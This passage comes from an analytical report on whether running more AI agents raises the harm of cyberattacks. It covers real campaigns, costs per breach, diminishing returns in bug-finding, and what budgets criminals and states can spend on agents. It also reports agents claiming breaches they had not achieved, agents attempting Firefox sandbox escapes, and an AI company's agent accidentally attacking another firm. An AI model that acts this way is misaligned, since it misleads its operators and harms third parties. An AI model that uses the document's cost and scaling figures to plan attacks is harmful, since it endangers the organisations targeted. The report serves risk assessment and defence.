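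This operator, a Chinese speaker, started on 25 September with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and breached sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens.

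These figures imply that the agents breached about 8% of their targets, at about $4 per target attempted, or $50 per breach. *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that NorForge estimated a similar cost, around $5, for a typical Cairn project. In the harm formula, *p* was about 8% when *b* was about $4 worth of tokens. This is only one point on the curve relating *p* to *b*, for targets the operator picked, and nobody knows whether spending $40 on each site would have doubled the breach rate or barely changed it.

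A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. If the failed attempts took as long, attacking all 1,200 sites needed more than 27,000 hours of work. One agent attacking one site at a time would have needed about three years. The campaign took three weeks, so its agents would have been attacking about 55 sites at once on average. These figures are rough, because the failed attempts may have been much shorter.

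The campaign is better evidence for the value of breadth than PaperCut is, even though it had fewer victims. Each shop had its own software and mistakes, so the agents had to find a separate way into each one. At one large company, they found nothing wrong with the main application, searched public records for other systems the company owned, and eventually got in through a forgotten control panel. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience in security, was impressed. The agents tailored the attack to each site for about $4, work that used to need skilled people.

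There are signs of the same change elsewhere. Analysts cited in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) say that hackers increasingly build new malware for each victim, which also makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

The damage is much less certain than the number of breaches. Satter could not establish how much data the agents had taken. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hacked site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information. The Cummins site belonged to an outside vendor. At these three companies, *v* may have been little more than the cost of cleaning up.

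Smaller campaigns can do more damage than larger ones, so counting breaches is a poor way to compare their harm. In September the security firm Gambit documented another spree by AI agents that breached only 25 companies but took at least 600,000 credit card records. One of the other Cairn users that Fagerland watched also stole a large set of card data, and a third tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three groups using Cairn for theft or lasting access.

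### First access and deep control

In both campaigns, attacking many targets at once gave the attackers many more initial footholds. There is much less evidence that it helped them take full control of more networks. The PaperCut operator gained hundreds of footholds but had fully taken over only 12 networks when GreyNoise last looked, and no comparable count exists for Cairn.

The 12 organisations that lost control of their networks in the PaperCut campaign were 3% of its victims, but they would account for more than half the total damage if each suffered more than 32 times as much as each of the 383 that kept control. That seems quite possible. If the attacker never uses a foothold, the victim only has to investigate and change some passwords, while an attacker with full control can encrypt every machine and stop the organisation working.

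Whether more agents would raise that 3% depends on what limited it. If the agents lacked skill, a better model would help more than extra copies. If the limit was the operator's attention, letting agents handle the follow-up as well could remove it, and deep control would then grow with the number of agents. The PaperCut timings suggest that attention was at least part of the problem. Stolen credentials also remain useful until the victim changes them, so an operator can return to a foothold weeks later with a better model.

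Researchers disagree about what the $50 breaches mean. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) interviewed two of them. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, emphasised cost. Agents work day and night for a fraction of what human attackers cost, which he said "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said autonomous attacks are spreading mainly because the tools have become much better over the past year.

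Both can be right, but Ji's point makes it harder to use Cairn to support the strong claim. A hacker could also have paid for 1,200 attempts in 2024, but if the models of the time had almost no chance of success, the attempts would all have failed. Running many attempts became worth paying for once models were good enough to break into ordinary shop websites. The operator also seems to have used both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, so it is hard to say whether the cheaper model would have been enough on its own.

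### Campaigns where the agents did less

An earlier case shows that wide targeting can achieve nothing. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 on a Chinese-speaking hacker who had attacked more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with an agent running a DeepSeek model. The agent picked its own targets. It first found 84 installations of one product, but only one looked vulnerable, and a setting on it blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten families of software and switched to a more popular product with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form that accepts file uploads without a login, and the agent found no such form.

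The autonomous attempts compromised nobody, but the hacker, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Those 14 successes are about 3% of the targets. The total could be higher, because the hacker deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 saw it.

Unit 42 thinks the agent only narrowly failed, since nothing but the victims' settings stopped it. But requiring a login is an ordinary defence, and many targets will have something like it. A more capable agent might have looked for another way in, as the Cairn agents did a few months later. It is hard to tell whether the Cairn agents succeeded because of a better model, better software around it, or easier targets. The case also doesn't allow a clean comparison between agents and people, because the hacker attacked different products by hand.

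The sample was also small, which Unit 42 thinks was because the agent narrowed its search to save compute. An attack that fails on every system in a small campaign can still succeed on hundreds in a larger one. If none of 100 randomly chosen systems is vulnerable, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 750 victims across 25,000 systems. That figure is an upper limit rather than a prediction, because the agent's sample was probably not random and many of the systems never responded.

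Running agents together can also spread mistakes. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, a report from the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign in which an unsupported claim of a successful break-in carried over into later agents' tasks. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the system kept assigning work based on the claim. When agents rely on the same mistaken claim, adding more of them may only add more wasted work. The campaign did compromise some systems, and the attackers gained administrator access to a university's campus card system.

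The best-known case before 2026 was much narrower. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to a state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions during the attacks, and the model did most of the other work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to recent improvements in the models, including their general intelligence and ability to act as agents. This is closer to Ji's explanation than to Chandrasekaran's.

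A state could easily have paid to attack more than 30 targets, since the Cairn operator attempted 40 times as many for $5,000. But an intelligence service usually wants information from particular organisations, and breaking into a thousand online shops would not provide it. The number of targets is therefore weak evidence of the attacker's resources, and a small campaign against important targets can matter more than a wide one.

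### How the cases came to light

Most of these campaigns are public because somebody made a mistake. Fagerland found control panels that hackers had left open. SC Media reported that a second security company, Blackpoint, studied the PaperCut campaign through files in an exposed directory. Hunt.io's researchers found their case the same way. The hacker that Unit 42 studied had been fairly careful, but the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and published the entire workspace, including the hacker's passwords for AI services and the list of targets.

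Operators who make no such mistakes are largely missing from the evidence. They may be more skilled, in which case the known campaigns understate what agents can do. But failed campaigns are less likely to be reported in detail, which makes the evidence overstate what agents can do. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. Agents may also make exposure more common, since the agent itself made the mistake in Unit 42's case.

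Nearly all the details come from companies that sell security products, and Unit 42's report ends with a list of the Palo Alto Networks products that would help. These companies have a reason to publish striking cases, and often nobody else can check the data. For example, Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that the attribution of a campaign against Taiwan is based on a single company's analysis. The findings may still be right, and Unit 42 was open about the agent's failure.

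The Cairn case has better independent confirmation than most. Reuters independently reviewed the operator's activity and identified the victims, whom Fagerland had not named. SharkNinja and two smaller businesses confirmed that they had been hacked, Deere said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Cummins was still investigating. Most of the other companies did not reply. For those, the evidence is mainly the agents' own logs, and agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, as in Hunt.io's case.

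### The British assessment

Government agencies have different evidence because victims report incidents to them. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems.

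The NCSC thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The agents exploited known weaknesses, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists the advantages the agency thinks agents have over human attackers: they work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers.

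Other cases from the autumn fit this description. The security company CrowdStrike told Johnson about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker named the target, gave almost no further instructions, and found a way in after 90 minutes. Forlini reports that the AI coding company OpenCode told its users in October that an agent had been attacking it nonstop for 48 hours. A human team could do either, but it would have to neglect other targets meanwhile.

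In the formula's terms, the assessment is mostly about *n* and the cost of *b*. A weakness that attackers used to overlook because checking for it wasn't worth an expert's time becomes dangerous once checking costs a few dollars. That supports the view that scale has added to harm without much change in technique. The assessment also suggests a limit, since the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also fairly easy to detect because they produce a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

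The assessment describes the models that attackers were using in the autumn, which were mostly cheap and some months behind the best. A week later, after OpenAI's models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organisations to reassess their risk. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about attacks that had happened and the second is about what the strongest models could do in a test. If open-weight models keep following the best closed ones by four to seven months, "nothing novel" may not be a good description of attacks in the summer of 2027.

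It is not clear how much attacks have increased overall. As late as 3 November, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Some of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC counted may have replaced manual attacks. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that, by December, some security companies were turning clients away because they could not keep up with incidents, and that these companies blamed AI but others disagreed.

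The case studies and national figures don't separate the effect of running more agents from the effects of better models, better software and newly published flaws, which all arrived in the same few months. To isolate it, researchers would need two campaigns that used the same model, exploit and target list but different numbers of agents, and the documented attacks include no such pair. The PaperCut operator might have reached almost as many servers in those two days with 50 agents instead of hundreds, or only a fraction of them.

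## When does adding agents stop adding harm?

The harm formula has no upper limit on the number of targets. In practice, some attacks need hardly any agents, and others run into limits that extra agents can't remove. Whether it still makes sense to count agents depends a lot on the kind of attack.

### Finding a flaw once and using it many times

An attacker only has to discover a flaw once. After that, an ordinary script can exploit it on every vulnerable machine without any inference compute. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of WannaCry, a self-spreading program that used one Windows flaw to take over a huge number of computers.

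The cost of such a campaign is roughly *D* + *cn*, where *D* is the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit, *c* is the cost of using it on one more machine, and *n* is the number of machines. Since *c* is close to zero, if *D* is $100,000, the campaign costs about $10,000 per machine for ten machines and about $1 per machine for 100,000. A limit on running agents would raise *D* but would not reduce *n*.

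A real discovery at that price shows that *D* is a poor predictor of the eventual harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard. Agents running Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 of usage. The researcher guiding them was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the code runs in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers published as a challenge.

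Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack had no victims. If a million devices had used the smallest version, the discovery would have cost the same, and anyone with the code could have attacked all of them. The attack would still have been impractical against larger keys. Anthropic spent about the same amount on an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody will ever carry it out.

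The objection therefore holds for attacks in which the exploit does the damage by itself. It is weaker when the attacker still has work to do after breaking in. One exploit opened all the PaperCut servers, but the networks behind them differed, so a person or program had to work through each one. The objection hardly applies to the Cairn campaign, where each shop needed its own way in. A flaw also loses value as its victims install the fix, so an attacker who wants a steady supply of new flaws has to incur *D* repeatedly.

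### Why the next bug costs more

Searching for new flaws gets harder as the easy ones run out. The clearest evidence comes from fuzzing, an older technique in which a program feeds random or slightly altered inputs to software until something crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. They estimated the effect of extra machines by speeding up the recorded runs, which assumes that the machines share everything they find with no overhead.

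On that assumption, twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. In one set of tests, 512 machines would have needed less than a minute to match what one machine did in nearly six hours. Finding new bugs takes far more machines. Going from 16 machines to 32 adds only about as many new bugs as going from one to two. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google stops finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five more with 2.5 million. An attacker would need at least 250 million to find another five.

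Their explanation uses a short formula. If one random input triggers bug *i* with chance *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected number of different bugs after *n* inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

The fuzzer will probably miss a bug until *n* is around 1/*p<sub>i</sub>* and find it soon afterwards. If the values of *p<sub>i</sub>* are spread evenly across powers of ten, each doubling of *n* then uncovers about the same number of bugs, as with the mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier. This would not hold if all the bugs were equally hard to find, because most would turn up at around the same *n*.

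The mathematics should also apply to AI agents that make repeated, independent attempts at the same code. But agents can read the code, keep notes on what they have tried and choose where to look next, so their chance of finding a given bug can rise during the search. This makes them more like people, whose returns seem to fall more slowly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as proportional to *t*<sup>−α</sup>, where *t* is time. It puts α between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers but at about 0.4 for the people who submitted bugs to a reward programme. When α is above 1, the total number of bugs found approaches a ceiling, but when it is 0.4, a search that lasts ten times as long finds about four times as many.

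### What the AI bug hunts found

Agents can get past the point where a fuzzer stalls. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a test on 54 flaws in Java programs. A fuzzer exploited eight of them with three processor cores in 12 hours, and still only eight with 33 times the processor time (50 cores for 24 hours). When the team added language-model agents to the fuzzer, the best combination exploited 41. GLM-5, an open-weight model, helped exploit 35 for $392, while the larger fuzzing run cost $3,264. The fuzzer stalled because random changes to its inputs almost never produce something like a valid archive file with a malicious path inside it.

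Whether the agents themselves then stall seems to depend on the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents 12 core components of Windows to search for bugs, without source code or hints, and up to 3 million output tokens per run. Across the 12 components, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51 bugs in the first million tokens, another 22 in the second and 43 in the third. Grok 4.7 found only one new bug in its last million tokens and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only two, though both kept submitting reports to the end.

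The fuzzing result held fairly well for the two weaker models, but not yet for the strongest one. Each curve has only three points, though, and GPT-6 Sol would presumably slow down eventually. The weaker models might also have gained more from fresh starts than from longer runs.

Kim and colleagues also looked at why models missed bugs. For 77 of 110 findings of previously unknown flaws, another model had already inspected the same code and never reported a bug there. Running more copies of that model to read more code would not have helped much, unless a second reading of the same code caught the bug. This is evidence against the strong claim, at least for hard targets.

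Coverage can matter more than skill in finding software flaws. In July, PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, described a flaw that an autonomous agent had missed after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A local model with simpler software went through the code file by file, used 120 million tokens, and found the flaw every time. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file. PentesterLab (2026) also reports that when the company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recent flaws, pooling the three runs substantially improved the coverage of most models.

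Searchers that don't share their results also waste effort finding the same bugs. In *SWE-Test* (2026), five models searched a set of programs for 12 hours each and made 18 detections of only 13 distinct bugs. Copies of a single model would probably overlap more. Böhme and Falk found the same problem with fuzzers: 32 machines that didn't share what they learned did little better than 32 that didn't use it at all.

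Published figures give some idea of what larger hunts cost. The OpenBSD row comes from Anthropic's account, as quoted in Corgea's *Given enough inference all bugs all shallow*, and the Firefox row comes from HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*.

| Target and model | Size of search | Usage cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD operating system, Mythos Preview | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | One critical flaw and several dozen other findings |
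| Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 | About 6,000 files in two weeks | – | 112 reports, 22 confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| 12 Windows components, seven models | 204 runs, 4,119 agent-hours | $53,500 | 146 previously unknown flaws |
| HAWK, Mythos Preview | About 60 hours | About $100,000 | One attack |

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) estimates that the OpenBSD search cost at most $417 to $833 per finding, depending on how many findings "several dozen" means. The Windows search works out at about $370 per unknown flaw. Finding the attack on HAWK cost more than a hundred times as much. These figures don't show where returns began to fall. The last 500 OpenBSD runs, for example, may have found half the flaws or none of them.

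They also don't separate the effect of spending from the effect of the model's skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations, which rose after Mythos Preview's release to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of them too, since Anthropic's programme for defenders included up to $100 million in usage credits. Writing working exploits did depend on the better model. Scale may therefore have mattered more for finding flaws than the headlines about the model suggested.

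Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had few flaws left to find after its maintainers had used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. But an attacker seldom needs a flaw in curl specifically. Böhme and Falk note that in a program nobody has fuzzed, most of the flaws turn up with relatively few resources. An attacker who moves to another unfuzzed program when returns fall can therefore keep finding flaws with relatively little effort for a long time.

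### Running out of targets

An attack on one product can only reach machines that run a vulnerable version of it. The PaperCut operator's early list had 1,005 addresses, so if all 440 breached servers came from that list, more agents could have increased the total to at most about 2.3 times as many.

The harm per target usually falls long before attackers run out of targets, because they attack the weakest and most valuable ones first. In an invented example, all targets are equally easy to break into, but the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Attacking the 10,000 most valuable targets instead of the top 1,000 then takes ten times as many attempts but does only about 31% more damage.

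However, the number of targets worth attacking depends on the price of an attempt. At the Cairn campaign's rough figures of $4 per attempt and an 8% success rate, a break-in has to bring in $50 to cover the cost of tokens. At 40 cents per attempt, it would only have to bring in $5, and many more small businesses would become worth attacking. Newly discovered flaws also make patched organisations vulnerable again, and attackers with a better model can retry sites that kept the last one out. Running out of targets therefore limits a single campaign much more than a year of attacks. The extra victims will tend to be poorer, so harm should still grow more slowly than the number of attempts.

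### Detection and the time it takes to respond

Attacks on many targets are hard to hide. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of provoking a response that ends the campaign, such as an emergency fix or the loss of the attacker's accounts. The campaign will then last 1,000 attempts on average, and adding agents will make those attempts happen sooner without raising that average.

That calculation assumes an instant response, but real responses take days or weeks. If defenders take a week to respond and each break-in takes 23 hours, as it typically did in the Cairn campaign, one agent can attack about seven sites in that time and a hundred agents can attack about 730. When the response is delayed, harm grows with the number of agents running at once, so detection can make that number more important. Additional agents work against a spy who wants to stay in one network for months, because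 each one is another chance to be noticed.

### Defenders with agents of their own

Defenders can run the same searches, and they also benefit from reuse because one fix protects every user who installs it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes running agents on many virtual machines at once, each looking for bugs in one file. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month during 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, of which Mythos Preview had found at least 271.

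The agents could work in parallel more easily than the people could. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the capacity to check, fix and ship is now the scarce resource. In the earlier Firefox search with Opus 4.6, Mozilla received about five reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs two hours per report (invented figures), checking costs about $1,000 per confirmed flaw, which is more than the model's share of the cost in the OpenBSD search. Better models reduce this cost because they raise fewer false alarms.

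An attacker can skip most of this work. An exploit that fails on a test copy wastes only a few tokens, and the attacker doesn't have to write a patch that works for millions of users. Withers adds that defenders may be unable to afford to run the best models on everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra spending did little for investigations of past incidents, which also suggests that attackers have an advantage, though the finding has the weaknesses described earlier.

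Defenders' searches help more when a program has fewer flaws. If it has 30 serious flaws and the defender finds 25, only five are left for an attacker. If it has 6,000, in HackerOne's example, fixing one makes no visible difference, and an attacker's agents will probably find some that the defender's agents missed. The curl result suggests that heavily examined programs can get close to having few flaws left. Firefox had not reached that point when Mozilla published its account, because Mozilla was still finding bugs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, which suggests that most software is closer to having many.

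Changing a program's design can work better than fixing bugs one at a time. Security researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox, the barrier around code from websites, by tampering with shared objects in the browser's privileged part. Mozilla froze those objects by default, and later found in its logs many attempts by agents to escape this way, which the new design had stopped. In the formula, a change like this sets *p* to zero for a whole method of attack, however many agents try it. Agents did still find other ways out of the sandbox.

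### Work that agents cannot share

Some steps have to wait for others. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *m* agents divide the rest perfectly, Amdahl's law gives the gain in speed:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/m}$$

When *s* is 10%, ten agents work 5.3 times as fast as one and a hundred work 9.2 times as fast, but no number of agents can work more than ten times as fast.

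The AES attack had a much larger fixed part. Mythos Preview discovered it in about a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Ten times as many agents, dividing the discovery work perfectly, would have shortened the whole project from about 37 days to about 31. Attackers usually spend less time checking, because they can run an exploit to see whether it works. The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES one because it could also be tested by running it.

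Agents also spend time reading each other's messages and avoiding duplicate work. Suppose each additional agent adds coordination time equal to 0.1% of the original single-agent time. With *s* still at 10%, the fastest team has about 30 agents and works 6.3 times as fast as one agent, while a team of 100 works only 4.8 times as fast. The 0.1% is invented, and good software could lower it, but any overhead that grows with each agent eventually outweighs the time saved by adding another.

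Coordination can be worth the overhead. In the HAWK project, one agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, while a second found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until both agreed. A single agent might well have rejected the idea and stopped there.

All of this concerns agents working on one problem. A hundred agents attacking a hundred unrelated shops hardly need to communicate, and they finish in about the time one agent needs for one shop. The steps within each intrusion must still happen in order, which delays each victim's loss but doesn't limit the number of victims. Amdahl's law therefore limits the gain from putting a thousand agents on one network much more than the gain from spreading them over a thousand networks.

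### Four kinds of attack

The ratings below are judgements, and each is for a change in one quantity while the other two stay the same. "Instances" means the number of agents running at once, and "run length" means the number of tokens each agent may use on a target.

| Attack | Instances | Run length | Model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass exploitation by script | Weak once the exploit exists. More agents can speed up the search for a flaw. | Weak once the exploit exists. | Strong for finding the flaw and writing the exploit, then weak. |
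| Target-by-target intrusion | Strong, until good targets run out or defenders respond. | Moderate. Each attempt needs enough tokens to finish, but trying another target soon becomes a better use of them. | Strong until the model can break into ordinary targets, then moderate. |
| Long espionage | Weak. There are few targets, and more activity raises the risk of detection. | Strong. The spy has to keep access and work through the network for months. | Strong. The agent must avoid both detection and serious mistakes. |
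| One hardened target | Weak below the quality floor. Moderate above it, where repeated attempts can succeed. | Weak below the floor, often strong above it. | Very strong. It decides whether the other two matter at all. |

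## How many agents can different actors afford to run?

Extra agents add the most harm when each target needs its own break-in, so the number of agents an attacker can pay for matters for those attacks. At mid-2026 prices, $5,000 would run one agent on one of Anthropic's Claude models for about a month, or about 80 agents on a cheap open-weight model for the same time. The cheap agents are less skilled, though, and some targets would withstand any number of them.

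### The price of a run

In a July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI estimated the cost of a run on its range The Last Ones if the agent uses all 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table shows how many runs three budgets would buy. The smallest is roughly what the Cairn operator spent, and the others are round numbers for a well-funded criminal group and a state.

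| Budget | Runs on Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Runs on GLM-5.2 | Runs on DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 58 | 108 | 4,200 |
| $1 million | 11,800 | 21,700 | 840,000 |
| $100 million | 1.2 million | 2.2 million | 84 million |

Paying for a run does not guarantee a breach. AISI reported that none of these four models completely took over the range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. If DeepSeek V4-Pro is below the quality floor for that network, 84 million runs would produce no takeovers, though they might still breach a great many badly maintained websites.

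For a model that succeeds only some of the time, the useful figure is the cost per success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten runs. If each run cost $46, as with GLM-5.2, a takeover would cost about $460. But one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the cost could be as low as $100 or as high as $18,000. The Last Ones also has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route in, so taking over a real company's network would probably cost more.

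Using a cheaper model saves money on tasks it can do. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker's costs could differ.

### From tokens to simultaneous agents

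A budget buys a total number of tokens. To find out how many agents can run at once, divide that total by the tokens each agent uses per second and by the number of seconds the campaign lasts:

$$N = \frac{T}{r\,t}$$

Here *N* is the number of instances running at once, *T* is the total number of tokens, *r* is the number of tokens per second per instance, and *t* is the time in seconds.

Two cases described earlier give an idea of *r*. Heelan's hardest exploit took 50 million tokens in just over three hours, or about 4,500 tokens per second. In PentesterLab's account, the agent that missed a flaw used 60 million tokens in almost 12 hours, or about 1,400 per second. Agents write much more slowly than that, so most of the tokens are probably text that the agent rereads before each new command. Providers usually charge less for reread text. At a round 2,000 tokens per second, a 100-million-token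 run takes about 14 hours.

At that speed, $1 million spent on GLM-5.2 buys about 2.2 trillion tokens, which could run any of these campaigns:

| Length of campaign | Agents running at once |
|---|---|
| One day | 12,600 |
| One month | 420 |
| One year | 34 |

All three campaigns use the same number of tokens and make the same 21,700 runs. The one-day surge suits an attacker racing against a software fix, as the PaperCut operator was, and the year-long operation suits a spy trying to avoid notice. The token total therefore doesn't show which kind of campaign to expect.

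The estimate agrees fairly well with what attackers have done. At 2,000 tokens per second, $5,000 of DeepSeek V4-Pro would run about 115 agents for three weeks, while the Cairn operator seems to have had about 55 running at once, on a mixture of models. By the same formula, an agent-hour costs about 9 cents on DeepSeek V4-Pro and $6 on Opus. The Windows bug search by Kim and colleagues cost an average of $13 per agent-hour across seven models, so $6 may be too low for newer models or for agents that write more.

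### From chips to agents

An operator who owns or rents chips has a different limit. If each chip can process *h* tokens per second, then *C* chips can run

$$N = \frac{C\,h}{r}$$

agents at once. The value of *h* depends on the size of the model, the amount of text each agent is working with, and how much of the rereading the software can skip.

The experiment with self-spreading malicious software, described at the start, measured the number of agents per chip more directly. Each newer GPU handled roughly six requests at once, so 100 GPUs would serve about 600 agents, and the one-day surge of 12,600 agents would need about 2,100 GPUs. A model like GLM-5.2 would probably need more, because the experiment's model fitted on one GPU, whereas the largest models have to be split across several. The experiment's limit on simultaneous requests also doesn't show that a GPU could process the 12,000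 tokens per second needed to run six agents at 2,000 tokens per second each.

A surge therefore needs a lot of hardware at once, even if the total bill is modest. An attacker who buys tokens from a provider doesn't need to own the hardware, but the provider needs enough spare capacity and has to accept a new customer who suddenly wants thousands of agents. The long campaign avoids both problems because its 34 agents would fit on six GPUs, at six agents per GPU.

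The number of agents each chip can run is also rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate includes the effects of memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for agents but which raw computing capacity, in calculations per second, does not measure. On those figures, someone who tracked only raw computing capacity would have underestimated the world's capacity to run agents at the end of the year by almost half.

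### Criminals, states and AI companies

The budgets in this table are illustrative, and the numbers of agents assume 2,000 tokens per second.

| Actor | Money for a campaign | Agents for one month | Hardware | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | $5,000 | 2 on GLM-5.2 or 80 on DeepSeek V4-Pro | A home computer, or capacity bought from a provider | Open-weight models, and closed models through ordinary or stolen accounts |
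| Criminal group | $1 million | 420 or 16,000 | Rented or stolen capacity | The same, with more accounts and people to manage them |
| State | $100 million | 42,000 or 1.6 million | Large data centres in a few countries, rented capacity elsewhere | Possibly the best models, if a domestic company cooperates or spies steal the files |
| Leading AI company | Billions of dollars | Hundreds of thousands on its own best models | Some of the largest data centres in the world | The best models, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards |

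The company has far more resources than the other actors. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $85 per run, that would pay for about 750,000 agents working all quarter. The company needs most of its capacity for training, research and customers, but 1% of that quarter's spending would equal the state's whole budget in the table. Its own costs should also be lower than the prices it charges.

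The comparison includes AI companies, although they are unlikely to attack anyone on purpose, because their agents can attack someone by accident, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. Another reason is that an intruder who took control of a company's systems might be able to use its chips and models together. A criminal who steals only a model's files still has to find computers to run the model on.

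States have very different amounts of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI describes as the largest in the world. That gap matters a lot for training the best models, but much less for running a hacking campaign. At six agents per GPU, 42,000 agents would need 7,000 GPUs, or several times that for a large model. A country with even one big data centre could probably spare these GPUs for a month, and a country without one would have to rent them.

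A state also tends to care about fewer targets. If it divided $100 million evenly among 100 networks, it would have $1 million for each, enough for 21,700 runs on GLM-5.2. Extra runs beyond that would add very little, so the state would gain more from a better model than from a larger budget. The lone criminal with 1,200 possible victims would gain from both.

### What open-weight models offer an attacker

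Without help from a leading company, an attacker's best option is usually an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the scores of the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months across all subjects since January, so open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their estimates don't show that the gap has grown since July.

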